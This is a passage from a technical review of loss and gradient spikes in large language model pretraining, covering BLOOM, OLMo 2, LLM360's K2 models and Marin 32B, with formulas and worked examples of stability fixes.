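The first layer of a language model, the embedding, turns each token into a vector of h numbers. Nothing in the standard GPT-2 design fixes the size of these vectors. BigScience added a layer normalization (LayerNorm) directly after the embedding:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = a_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}} + b_i$$

Here μ and s² are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, ε is a tiny constant, and a and b are learned weights. The size of the normalized vector depends only on a and b, however large the embedding vector grows. Because the layer has its own weights, engineers cannot add it to stabilize a run already under way.

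The idea came from bitsandbytes, a software library whose "stable embedding" combines this normalization with a different embedding initialization. *tr8b-104B-logs* lists an experiment named "bnb", the library's usual abbreviation, that began on 3 November 2021, two days after the last job of the halved-learning-rate run. According to *BLOOM*, the extra LayerNorm significantly improved the 104B's stability, and the engineers wrote in their notes that it helped a lot with spikes from which a run could not recover. As with the initial weights, this evidence comes from comparing 104B experiments before and after the change, not from a controlled test. Despite the improvement, Hugging Face still calls the 104B model a complete failure.

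The loss of accuracy from the extra layer is better established. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with and without the extra LayerNorm on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Average zero-shot accuracy (with no worked examples in the prompt) on 27 tasks was 43.46% without it and 42.24% with it.

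Random guessing would score 33.3%, so a drop of 1.22 points removes about 12% of the model's margin over chance. The model without the extra LayerNorm had already reached 42.79% after 112 billion tokens, so adding the layer lowered the score by more than nearly tripling the training data raised it.

The result comes from one model of each kind, with no repeats using other seeds, and both models were far smaller than BLOOM. *BLOOM* questions whether findings at 1.3 billion parameters apply to larger models, since other researchers had found that unusually large activations appear in models above about 6.7 billion. BigScience accepted the extra layer's likely drawback to reduce the risk of divergence, though the paper acknowledges that bf16 may have made the layer unnecessary.

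### Cleaner data

*Understanding Training Loss Patterns* names FP16 and training data with a lot of garbage in it as two main obstacles for the 104B. *BLOOM* does not mention data when it discusses the instabilities, so the team's accounts differ on this point.

BLOOM's training data, ROOTS, went through much more cleaning. Fluent speakers set the filtering thresholds for each language. The team manually checked which filters suited each source, and it also removed near-duplicate documents. The aim was to keep text written "by humans for humans". The BLOOM paper does not describe any filter chosen for its effect on training stability, whereas Meta filtered OPT-175B's data partly to improve stability.

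No experiment isolated the effect of the data cleaning. The 13B model is a partial counterexample to the idea that poor data caused the instability. BigScience trained it in FP16 for 300 billion tokens on OSCAR, a collection of web text, and the run finished, although Le Scao and colleagues blamed the model's weak test results on the poor quality of OSCAR's English text. About 38% of ROOTS also came from OSCAR, though from a newer version and after filtering.

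### What a comparison with OPT-175B adds

OPT-175B was similar in size to BLOOM and ran only months earlier. Its initial weights were nearly as small as BLOOM's, but its engineers still had to use a learning rate below BLOOM's peak. Small initial weights and a moderate learning rate were therefore not enough to keep a model of this size stable.

Unlike BLOOM, OPT-175B used FP16, had no 32-bit master weights and had no extra LayerNorm after the embedding. BLOOM also used ALiBi, which encodes word order by weakening attention between distant tokens. Le Scao and colleagues adopted it because it gave the best zero-shot results at 1.3 billion parameters, but *BLOOM* reports that it also made training smoother. The engineers did not include ALiBi in their explanations for BLOOM's stability, although it was another change from the 104B run. Two unstable FP16 runs and one stable bf16 run are consistent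 with the number format being decisive, but also with several other explanations.

BigScience had little computing time left for a control run. Le Scao and colleagues put the budget at 1,161,216 GPU-hours, and BLOOM used 1,082,990. The remainder would have run BLOOM's 384 GPUs for eight and a half days, enough for about 7,000 iterations at full batch size, whereas the 104B's huge spike at the halved learning rate came at iteration 11,500.

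## OLMo: measuring spikes and redesigning the model to remove them

After its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained unstably in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ran controlled tests of the kind BigScience lacked. It published the results with the training logs and thousands of checkpoints.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with the unstable run, OLMo-0424, named after its April 2024 release. The loss spiked suddenly and often, and the gradient norm did so even more often. The gradient norm also rose slowly over the whole run, and spikes became more frequent as it rose. In the team's experiments, larger models spiked more often. The team concluded that the two problems together would make bigger runs diverge.

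The larger gradient spikes often came before loss spikes. *K2-Horizon* found, however, that the gradient norm gave little warning of a spike. It modelled the chance of a spike starting at each step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. The two findings can both hold if gradient spikes are far more common than loss spikes, because most gradient spikes would then not lead to a loss spike, even if nearly every loss spike followed one.

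### Shrinking activations and outlier features

Ai2 first looked for causes in saved checkpoints. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) measured how the sizes of weights and activations changed during training. The checkpoints came from OLMo 7B 0724, the July release, so the measurements may not describe the April model exactly.

Earlier work on T5 had found that weights grow during pretraining, but in OLMo the average size of the weights outside the embedding fell throughout. Merrill ran 500 documents through each checkpoint and found that activations also shrank, though the decline levelled off in the final layer. Among the other layers, activations were smallest in the early ones.

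A few values moved the other way. One of Merrill's two measures of such outliers compares two ways of adding up the n entries of a vector θ:

$$\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_1}$$

The outlier measure divides the square root of the sum of squares by the sum of absolute values, scaled to equal 1 when all entries have the same size. It rises when a few entries are much larger than the rest. In a vector of 4,096 entries, for example, ten entries twenty times as large as the others raise it to 1.34. For OLMo's weights, the measure fell at first and began to rise after 40,000 steps. Outliers among the activations appeared early in training, mostly in the first layers. The embedding layer ended up with ten activations above its starting range, while layers past the twelfth had at most one each.

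Merrill conjectured that both trends could cause instability. Small activations can produce large gradients when they enter a normalization layer, and large outliers can cause rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. The evidence is indirect because the trends are gradual and the analysis did not compare them with the timing of individual spikes or with the same measurements from a stable run. The OLMo 2 team later tested the idea about small embeddings by changing how it trained them, but it reports no experiment aimed at outliers.

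### The spike score

A spike that lasts a few steps is hard to see on a plot of several hundred thousand steps, so the OLMo 2 team used a spike score. This is the percentage of values in a series that lie at least seven standard deviations from the rolling average of the last 1,000 values. The team applied it mainly to the training loss and the gradient norm.

An example with a window of ten values instead of 1,000 shows how the score works. Suppose the gradient norm alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 for ten steps, jumps to 2.0 for two steps, then alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 for eight more. Each window here covers the ten values before the current one.

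| Step | Value | Average of window | Standard deviation | Distance from average | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 standard deviations | yes |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 2.9 standard deviations | no |
| 13 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.7 standard deviations | no |

The second 2.0 does not count because the first increased the standard deviation. Steps 14 to 20 do not count either, so one of the ten values with a full window before it qualifies, and the score is 10%.

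With a window of 1,000, one spike barely affects how the next is scored. But if a series jumped by ten standard deviations and stayed there, only about the first eleven steps would count as spikes. A slow rise would not count at all, because the average would rise with it. The score therefore captures sudden spikes, and the OLMo 2 team had to judge slow growth from the curves.

The spike score counts drops in loss as well as rises, whereas the K2 Team's rule counts only rises. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run whose loss dipped 16 times in each phase of training, whenever the model reached a cluster of duplicate documents. The dips were faint, but deeper ones would have raised the spike score without any instability.

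Spike scores are comparable only when teams use the same settings. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) uses the OLMo 2 definition and reports gradient spike scores between 0.0054% and 0.0458% for five 450-million-parameter models. Ai2 later changed the threshold to six standard deviations and the window to 128 values, which gives slightly higher scores.

### Filtering out repeated text

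The team found many long runs of repeated n-grams (sequences of n tokens) in the batches where spikes occurred, such as one symbol or short phrase repeated over and over. It began removing every document in which an n-gram of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row. As a further safeguard, the training software detected such runs while loading data and excluded them from the loss.

In a comparison of two runs, leaving sequences of repeated text out of the loss removed many of the gradient spikes, though not all, and did not affect the slow growth in the gradient norm. Part of the improvement follows directly from the method, since text left out of the loss cannot contribute to the gradient. The comparison still shows that repeated text accounted for many of the spikes.

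The *Mellum2 Technical Report* supports this finding. It traces two loss spikes at the very start of training to stretches of data with very little variety, such as a single token repeated across the whole context.

Repetition alone is not enough to cause a spike, however. Walsh and colleagues found that the same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling. Some sequences associated with spikes also appeared in batches that caused none. BigScience's reseeding experiments left open whether bad text or a vulnerable model was to blame for spikes, and these findings suggest that in OLMo it often took both.

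### Larger initial weights

OLMo-0424 initialized later layers with smaller weights. The standard deviation was 1/√d for the matrices that take in a block's input and 1/√(2dl) for those that produce its output, where d is the model's width and l is the layer number. At a width of 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.016 for the input matrices, while for the output matrices it falls from 0.011 in the first layer to 0.002 in the 32nd. OLMo 2 initializes all weights with a standard deviation of 0.02.

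To compare the two schemes using little compute, the team created a test run that spiked early, mainly by shortening the learning-rate warmup. Changing the initialization in this run removed the loss spikes and cut the gradient spike score from 0.40 to 0.03, or from one step in 250 to about one in 3,300. The model learned slightly more slowly at first, which the team made up for with other settings. This is the largest improvement in any of the team's tests, but the run was designed to be unstable, so the benefit could be smaller with a normal warmup.

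The team also examined untrained models to see why the new scheme might help. It passed 50 documents through each model, averaged the activations at the first and last layers into vectors v and v′, and computed a growth exponent:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n_{\text{layers}}}\,\ln\frac{\lVert v'\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

It did the same for the gradients. A value near zero means signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Over 32 layers, an exponent of 0.1 would multiply them by about 25, and an exponent of 0.01 by about 1.4. The new scheme gave values closer to zero at every width tested.

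BigScience had reached the opposite conclusion with its 104B model, for which 0.02 was far too large. A good initial size depends on the rest of the model's design, and the difference in width explains part of the disagreement. At a standard deviation of 0.02, the measure hσ² from the previous section is 1.6 at OLMo's width of 4,096 and 4.6 in the 104B. OLMo 2 also normalizes its attention queries and keys, so large initial weights cannot inflate its attention scores as they could in the 104B.

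### Normalizing outputs, queries and keys

OLMo-0424 used a LayerNorm without learned weights. OLMo 2 replaced it with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square and does not subtract the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = a_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here h is the number of entries in x, and each a is a learned weight called a gain. The team found no difference between the two kinds of normalization in its tests. It switched to RMSNorm because that was the standard choice and the software bugs that had once ruled it out no longer mattered.

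Chen and colleagues did find that learned gains in RMSNorm substantially reduced short loss spikes. They trained five pairs of models, and the two models in each pair had the same random seed and differed only in whether they used gains. Their runs used unusually high learning rates to provoke spikes, so gains may matter mainly for models already close to instability. The OLMo 2 test changed the type of normalization along with the gains.

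The team made a bigger change by moving the normalization. In OLMo-0424, as in most models, it came before each attention or feed-forward block:

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

In OLMo 2, it comes after:

$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x))$$

The feed-forward block changes in the same way. In the old design, a block could add an arbitrarily large output to the running total x. The new design limits the size of each addition, although the learned gains can still raise the limit.

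The team combined this with QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys that attention compares. For tokens i and j, the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_Q x_i), \quad k_j = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K x_j)$$

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d_h is the number of entries in each query or key. If the software normalizes each attention head separately and all gains are 1, every query and key has a length of √d_h, so no score can exceed √d_h. For vectors of 128 entries, that is 11.3. OLMo-0424 had a cruder safeguard that clipped each entry to between −8 and 8, which would still allow scores as high as 724. The safer attention calculation that BigScience tried reduced only the intermediate numbers and left the scores themselves free to grow.

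Walsh and colleagues report that neither moving the normalization nor adding QK-norm worked well alone. Together, the two changes lowered the gradient spike score from 0.108 to 0.069 and reduced the slow growth. The team published no scores for the separate tests, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

*OLMoE* (2024), which describes an Ai2 model that activates only part of its network for each token, reports a different result for QK-norm alone. QK-norm slightly improved the training loss and prevented a large gradient spike, but slowed training by almost 10%. It may therefore work by itself in some designs. The Marin team added it to its 32B model partway through training.

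### Z-loss

The final layer of a language model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit z_j and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, Z. Z-loss adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss when the logarithm of Z moves away from zero:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(\ln Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}$$

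V is the size of the vocabulary. With λ at 10⁻⁴, the penalty is 0.01 nats when ln Z is 10 and 1 nat when ln Z is 100. Walsh and colleagues give λ as 10⁻⁴ in their discussion of z-loss but as 10⁻⁵ in their summary of the architecture.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary training loss does not penalize such a drift. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but Chen and colleagues found that it matters with 16-bit numbers. In bfloat16, for example, once logits drift up to around 100, differences between them much smaller than 0.5 are lost to rounding. In their experiments, z-loss reduced this rounding error and made training more stable, though some runs that used it still failed at the highest learning rate.

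The OLMo 2 team adopted z-loss because other teams had found it useful, and published no comparison of training with and without it. The team did compare two implementations, which gave the same loss but different gradients, probably because of differences in precision. The z-loss curves drifted apart, but the cross-entropy loss and test results did not. The team still discarded the branch that used the new implementation and retrained from the point where the two branches had split.

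### AdamW's epsilon and embedding weight decay

OLMo 2 lowered ε, the small constant in the divisor of AdamW's updates, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. This change affects the size of updates because individual gradient components are tiny in a large model. For example, a gradient norm of 0.3 spread evenly over 7 billion weights gives components of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. A steady gradient of that size would move a weight by about a quarter of the learning rate at each step with the old ε, and by nearly the full learning rate with the new one.

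In the team's test, larger updates made the gradient norm settle much sooner and stay lower, and the loss fell faster. The team attributes this to larger early updates helping the model move quickly through a period in which training had often been unstable. It gives no spike scores for this change.

The last change exempted the token embeddings from weight decay. OLMo used a weight decay of 0.1, the same as OPT-175B. At OLMo 2 7B's peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, this would shrink an embedding that received no gradient to about 5% of its original size in 100,000 steps. Small embeddings can produce large gradients in the early layers.

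In the test, embeddings with weight decay gradually shrank while the gradient norm rose. Without weight decay, the embeddings settled at a stable size, and the gradient spike score was 0.092 instead of 0.16. This supports Merrill's suspicion about small activations in the early layers, because changing how the embeddings were trained also changed the gradients.

The team also tried other published remedies for small embeddings, such as starting with larger ones or normalizing them as BLOOM did. These affected how fast the model learned. Dropping weight decay was simpler and avoided the extra layer that had lowered accuracy in BigScience's tests.

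### Which changes addressed which problem

| Change | Gradient spike score | Slow growth in gradient norm | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out repeated n-grams | fewer spikes, no score published | no effect | yes |
| New initialization | 0.40 → 0.03 | no result published | yes, with a short warmup |
| RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm | no difference | no difference | yes |
| Normalizing outputs, plus QK-norm | 0.108 → 0.069 | reduced | scores only for the pair |
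| Z-loss | no comparison published | no comparison published | no |
| Smaller ε | no score published | lower, steadier norm | yes |
| No weight decay on embeddings | 0.16 → 0.092 | reduced | yes |

Filtering out repeated text reduced spikes but not slow growth, which suggests that the two are separate problems. They are still connected, since removing weight decay from the embeddings helped with both, as did the combined normalization changes.

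The changes cannot be ranked by their scores, because the starting points range from 0.108 to 0.40 and the tests evidently used different baselines. Some of the differences could also be chance. In a run of 10,000 steps, scores of 0.108 and 0.069 would mean about 11 and 7 spiking steps, and spikes often come in clusters. Walsh and colleagues do not report repeating the runs with other random seeds.

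In the plot of the complete runs, OLMo 2's curves are much smoother than OLMo-0424's, which are full of spikes. But the data changed along with the design, so the plot does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduces part of this result. It describes a separate training run of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that included several experiments at once. The run showed no significant spikes in the loss or gradient norm, and both curves closely followed those of Ai2's original run. A 1B model is an easy test, though, because larger models spiked more often in Ai2's experiments.

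The redesigned model can still spike if the learning rate is too high. The OLMo 2 team tried several peak learning rates on its 7B model, which trained normally at rates up to 1.2 × 10⁻³, four times the one the team chose. At 3 × 10⁻³, the loss spiked several times during warmup without fully recovering, and the team stopped the run.

### Gradient spikes in Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept most of this design for new models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including QK-norm, normalized outputs, z-loss with a λ of 10⁻⁵ and no weight decay on embeddings. Their gradient norm plots use a 20-step moving average, which makes brief spikes look much smaller. With the usual weighting, a one-step jump from 0.3 to 3.0 would appear as a rise to about 0.56.

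In *Olmo Hybrid*, a later Ai2 project, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model that replaced three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory along the text. They used the newer version of the spike score to compare its gradient norm with that of Olmo 3 7B. Olmo 3's score was high and grew during training, while the hybrid's was lower and stayed flat. The OLMo 2 changes had therefore not eliminated gradient spikes, or their tendency to become more frequent over a long run.

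Merrill and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the hybrid design is more stable. The two models had somewhat different training data and learning-rate schedules, and repeated or unusual text in one data mixture could explain some of the gap. Ai2's newest models, the Olmicro suite, are also hybrids and have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

### Better models or smoother curves?

Walsh and colleagues state that loss spikes are known to harm a model's final performance and that stability was critical to OLMo 2's results. However, their stability tests measure gradients, losses and embedding sizes but do not compare benchmark scores for models trained with and without each change.

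OLMo 2 7B averaged 62.9 on Ai2's set of ten benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for OLMo-0424. It scored only 53.0 before mid-training, a short final stage on higher-quality text and mathematics, so most of the improvement came after the long stage that the stability work was meant to stabilize. The remaining 2.3 points also reflect new data and nearly twice as much computing.

Stability can permit higher learning rates, but in OLMo 2 a higher rate barely changed the average score. The team trained 7B models at two peak rates, one double the other, for 2 trillion tokens each, then put both through the same final training stage. Their average scores were 73.9 and 73.8. The model with the higher rate scored 2.8 points better on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, which the team considered worth further study.

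A smoother loss curve can come with a worse model. Chen and colleagues found that excluding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss from training hid the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Ai2's filter is safer in this respect because it excludes text for being repetitive, not for being hard to predict.

Later Ai2 models also show no simple link between gradient spikes and quality. Olmo 3 7B had a growing spike score but beat OLMo 2 7B in all five main groups of tests that Ettinger and colleagues report, though it was trained on better data. At the end of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid, which trained more steadily, beat Olmo 3 in mathematics and both groups of multiple-choice tests but trailed it in coding and general question answering.

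There is better evidence that the redesign let Ai2 train larger models. The team had expected the old design to diverge at larger scales. With the new design, it finished training OLMo 2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, both at higher peak learning rates than the 7B model. It did not publish a run of either size with the old design, so it is unknown how badly the old design would have failed.

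## LLM360 K2-65B: two spikes released with matching normal checkpoints

Ai2's tests showed how to make spikes rarer. LLM360 released checkpoints that let researchers compare what a model had learned with and without a spike, a comparison Ai2's tests did not make. The project, run mainly by researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the company Petuum, publishes the code, data, logs and intermediate checkpoints of its models. It divides the training data into numbered chunks and saves a checkpoint after each one, so researchers can look up which text a model was trained on between two checkpoints. One stated purpose is to let others reproduce rare faults such as loss spikes.

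### Amber's invalid losses

LLM360's first model, Amber, had 6.7 billion parameters. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that its loss became NaN on four of the 360 chunks of training data. NaN means "not a number" and is the result of an undefined calculation, such as infinity minus infinity. The engineers skipped all four chunks entirely. Each held about 3.5 billion tokens, and together they made up about 1.1% of the data.

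The engineers meant to train on the skipped chunks later, but these tended to produce NaN whenever they were used, even at the end of training. The engineers instead reused the first four chunks to complete the learning-rate schedule.

The Amber team suspects that optimizer resets may have caused the NaN losses. The software had not saved the optimizer's averages (although the paper's comparison table lists them as released), so AdamW restarted them from zero whenever training resumed. The first update after such a reset moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. A chunk that still fails after being moved to the end suggests bad data, but a reset could still be the cause if training had to resume shortly before that chunk. The team also considered numerical precision and an unlucky random state as possible causes.

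### The two K2 episodes

K2-65B, also called K2 Diamond, is about ten times as large as Amber and follows the design of Meta's LLaMA-65B. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a main stage of 360 chunks, all with nearly the same mix of sources, and a shorter stage of 20 chunks with longer texts. The loss spiked many times during pretraining, and two of the spikes were serious.

The first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints, according to LLM360's model card for it. The team restarted from checkpoint 160, and training returned to normal. A second spike began at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about 8 checkpoints.

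The released data counts allow a conversion into tokens and steps. The sources listed in LLM360's *K2*, the model's main card, add up to 1.3 trillion tokens for the main stage. Each batch held 2,040 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.18 million tokens. This gives

$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{12}}{360} \approx 3.61 \times 10^{9} \text{ tokens per checkpoint}$$

$$\frac{3.61 \times 10^{9}}{2040 \times 2048} \approx 864 \text{ steps per checkpoint}$$

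| | First spike | Second spike |
|---|---|---|
| Start | checkpoint 160 | checkpoint 186 |
| Tokens read before it | 578 billion | 672 billion |
| Approximate step | 138,000 | 161,000 |
| Length in checkpoints | about 34 | about 8 |
| Length in tokens | 34 × 3.61 = 123 billion | 8 × 3.61 = 29 billion |
| Length in steps | 34 × 864 = 29,400 | 8 × 864 = 6,900 |
| Share of the main stage | 9.4% | 2.2% |

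Liu and colleagues give the main stage 1.4 trillion tokens, which would increase the lengths by about 8%. The lower figure of 1.3 trillion is probably right, because 1.4 trillion is also the rounded total for both stages. A user also arrived at 1.3 trillion in *Stage 2 Dataset Table Looks Incorrect, Copied from K2-Chat*, a discussion on the dataset's web page, and pointed out that the data for the shorter stage was missing. The project team replied that it might have failed to upload that data. Both spikes fall in the main stage, so the missing data does not affect them.

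The conversion assumes that checkpoints on the spike branches were also one chunk apart, as their numbering suggests. By this conversion, the ten checkpoints listed on the first card, numbered 160 to 178, alone cover about 15,600 steps. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' remark that they continued training for "a few steps" after each spike so that others could study it.

By these approximate counts, both spike branches ended near checkpoint 194. Between checkpoints 186 and 194, K2-65B therefore had three versions, one on each spike branch and one on the final run.

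Two explanations from the earlier cases do not fit these spikes well. K2-65B trained in bfloat16, so FP16's narrow range cannot have caused them. A high learning rate is also a poor fit. On the planned schedule, the rate had fallen from a peak of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ by checkpoint 160 and 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ by checkpoint 186, and the run had already completed well over 100,000 steps at higher rates.

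### What changed at the restarts

LLM360 mentions no change to the learning rate, the random seed or any other setting at either restart, and does not say which checkpoint the second restart used. Liu and colleagues write only that they rolled back to "bypass" such spikes, which could mean skipping data or trying again. They had dropped whole chunks with Amber but probably did not do so here, because the released sequence has 360 chunks for the 360 checkpoints. They could still have skipped some batches or reordered text within a chunk.

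The K2-Horizon replays showed that a restart can get past a spike with no deliberate change. But according to *K2-Horizon*, spikes came back a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before it got past them with a rollback to step 200,000. The second K2-65B spike could likewise mean that the restart had left the underlying weakness in place, though the link between the two spikes is weaker in that run because some 22,500 steps of normal training separate checkpoint 160 from the second spike.

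### Benign and malignant spikes

Liu and colleagues call a spike benign if its effect on the model is insignificant, and malignant if it is destructive and calls for a rollback. In practice, they tell the two apart by length. Spikes usually come with large gradient norms, and the team argues that clipping at 1.0 can then keep the updates small. A malignant spike can last more than 100 steps, and some of its gradients are small, so clipping protects the model less.

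The argument about clipping is incomplete, because AdamW rescales whatever gradient it receives. But 100 steps might matter for another reason. K2-65B used a β₂ of 0.95, so after 100 steps the gradients from before the spike make up only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the second-moment estimate, and even less of the first-moment estimate. By then the optimizer's state comes almost entirely from the spike, and a return to normal text does not immediately restore it. Liu and colleagues call long spikes destructive on the basis of their own evaluations, and do not derive their threshold from this calculation.

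*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the paper on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, similarly separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which sometimes pushed benchmark results close to random guessing. Even for narrow spikes, the Ling engineers' software skipped the affected update and put the data back at a random later point in training. If the spike persisted, the software also lowered the learning rate. Reusing the data makes sense if spikes come from particular combinations of data and optimizer state, as the engineers believe.

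Nobody can apply the benign–malignant distinction with certainty while a spike is happening, and rolling back prevents the team from finding out whether the model would have recovered. Some branches of BigScience's 104B model returned to their old loss after 2,000 iterations, twenty times the length that LLM360 associates with malignant spikes. The first K2-65B spike had far longer than that to recover, but LLM360's wording does not make clear whether the loss had recovered when the branch ended or the team just stopped the run.

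### What the paired checkpoints allow

For every checkpoint it released from a spike, LLM360 also uploaded the normal checkpoint with the same number. The two versions of checkpoint 170, for example, both started from the weights at checkpoint 160, and each trained on ten more chunks, or about 36 billion tokens. These matched pairs are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in any large public run. OPT-175B and BLOOM offer none.

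A researcher could use the pairs to express the damage from a spike as lost training. If spike checkpoint 178 scored the same as normal checkpoint 166, for example, the spike would have set the model back 12 chunks, or about 43 billion tokens. Comparing the difference across successive pairs would also show whether the spike branch was catching up. Checkpoint 160 should be identical in both sets, so it can be used to check the numbering.

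The first card and the card for the second spike (LLM360, 2024) link to an online dashboard of evaluations. Neither card gives a benchmark score for a spike checkpoint, and neither does the technical report, so no published figures support the claim that long spikes are destructive. LLM360 released the pairs of checkpoints in the hope that others would study them, but no published study appears to have done so.

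Comparing the spike checkpoints with the normal ones gives only two events from one model. The events are not independent, because the second spike branch started from the normal run that followed the first spike. The restarts are undocumented, so the team may also have changed a setting or the order of the text, in which case the two members of a pair would differ in more than the spike. A different order within a chunk would matter less than a different mixture, since all chunks have nearly the same proportions.

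The comparison also lacks a second normal branch. Two normal runs from checkpoint 160 would also drift apart because of rounding or a change in data order, and their benchmark scores would differ somewhat by chance. Without knowing the size of that difference, a researcher could recognize a large effect of the spike but not a small one. The team also kept the normal branch because it trained well, so it may score slightly better than a typical run without a spike.

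The pairs also don't show how a spike starts. The next checkpoint after 160 on the first card is 162, about 1,700 steps later. Replaying the steps in between would require the optimizer's averages, which the release may not include. Liu and colleagues put the size of a checkpoint at over 100 gigabytes. The weights alone are 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, and AdamW's averages would add another 520 gigabytes if stored as 32-bit numbers.

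### Spikes in K2-V2

LLM360's next large model, the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, also had loss spikes. *K2-V2* reports that the vast majority occurred in the first 40% of the 1.25 million training steps, especially the first 20%. These figures include spikes on abandoned branches. The monitoring software detected a severe spike near step 464,000, 37% of the way through, and restarted the run. Gradient spikes were also more frequent in the first half. The underlying gradient norm rose until about the middle of the run and then fell.

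The K2 Team had turned the idea of a malignant spike into an automatic test. The software looks at a window of recent steps and restarts the run if two conditions hold:

$$\min(\text{loss in window}) > T_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \max(\text{loss in window}) > T_{\max}$$

The first condition requires the loss to stay high, and the second requires it to get very high at least once. For its largest model, *K2-Horizon* gives the values as ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. A one-step jump to 5.0 would not trigger a restart, but nine steps at 1.0 and one at 1.25 would. Ten steps is far fewer than the 100 that Liu and colleagues associated with malignant spikes. The thresholds are absolute losses, so engineers must reset them whenever the normal loss shifts.

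The team also tried to prevent spikes through its choice of weight decay. It had found in small models that spikes became more frequent when a quantity called the AdamW timescale was poorly tuned:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta \lambda T}$$

Here η is the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay and T the number of steps. The timescale τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which older updates fade from the weights. For K2-V2, the team set it to 0.1066, using a rule that adjusts τ for the number of training tokens per parameter. The same rule would have given about 0.32 for K2-65B, but the settings used for that model give about 0.21, roughly a third below what the team later considered a good value. It is unknown whether this contributed to the spikes, because the team reports no test of the timescale on a model of that size.

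K2-V2's spikes may have been concentrated early partly because its learning rate declined for most of the run. In K2-Horizon, the only model with a similar schedule had 91% of its spike episodes in the first 40% of training, compared with 43% to 67% in runs with a constant rate. The K2 Team suspects that a falling rate suppresses later spikes. K2-65B's rate was also falling, but its two serious spikes began 44% and 52% of the way through the main stage. A declining learning rate may make spikes less frequent without preventing every severe one.

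The *K2-V2* model card offers intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training but lists no branches from inside a spike.

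## Marin 32B: recovering spikes, one that did not recover, and an architecture change mid-run

LLM360 got K2-65B past its two serious spikes by restarting training, apparently without changing the model. In 2025 the Marin project tried restarts and several other remedies on its 32-billion-parameter model, but the spikes ended only when the team changed the architecture, 2.7 trillion tokens into a run that reached 6.4 trillion.

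Marin started at Stanford University in 2024 and develops its models in public. It documented the 32B run in *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, a report with live plots that it kept from June to October 2025, and in a retrospective published after the run.

### A recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters

The team reused most of the recipe from its 8B model, which followed Meta's Llama 3 design. The new model had the dimensions of OLMo 2 32B (64 layers and a width of 5,120) but not its QK-norm or its normalization of each block's output. The optimizer was AdamW with a peak learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴, and each batch held about 33.6 million tokens. About 97% of the text came from Nemotron-CC, a collection of filtered and synthetic web text. *Tootsie 32B*, a live report from the run's first weeks, notes that z-loss was on from the start, so drifting logits are an unlikely cause of the spikes.

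Earlier runs had given the team little reason to expect trouble. In its retrospective on the 8B model, Marin reports very few spikes at learning rates of 1.0 × 10⁻³ and later 1.7 × 10⁻³, although a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ had been unstable. Trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters were also smooth, and none of these models used QK-norm.

The 32B model spiked far more often, but for about 70,000 steps, or 2.3 trillion tokens, it recovered quickly each time. Outside advisers disagreed about whether this mattered. The team and many of the people it consulted thought a spike was acceptable if the model recovered quickly and stayed on its earlier trajectory. The model was also well ahead of the 8B at equal compute, though differences in data and batch size made that comparison rough.

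The data mixture alone does not explain why the 32B spiked more, because the 8B had trained on a very similar mixture for about 6 trillion tokens at more than twice the learning rate. Size alone is also a poor explanation if a 70B model trained smoothly, though that trial may have been too short to reveal the problem. Two other possible causes are the 32B's batches, which were two to eight times as large as the 8B's, and its learning rate, which may have been too high for its size. The team did not test these possibilities separately.

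### Clipping and skipping updates

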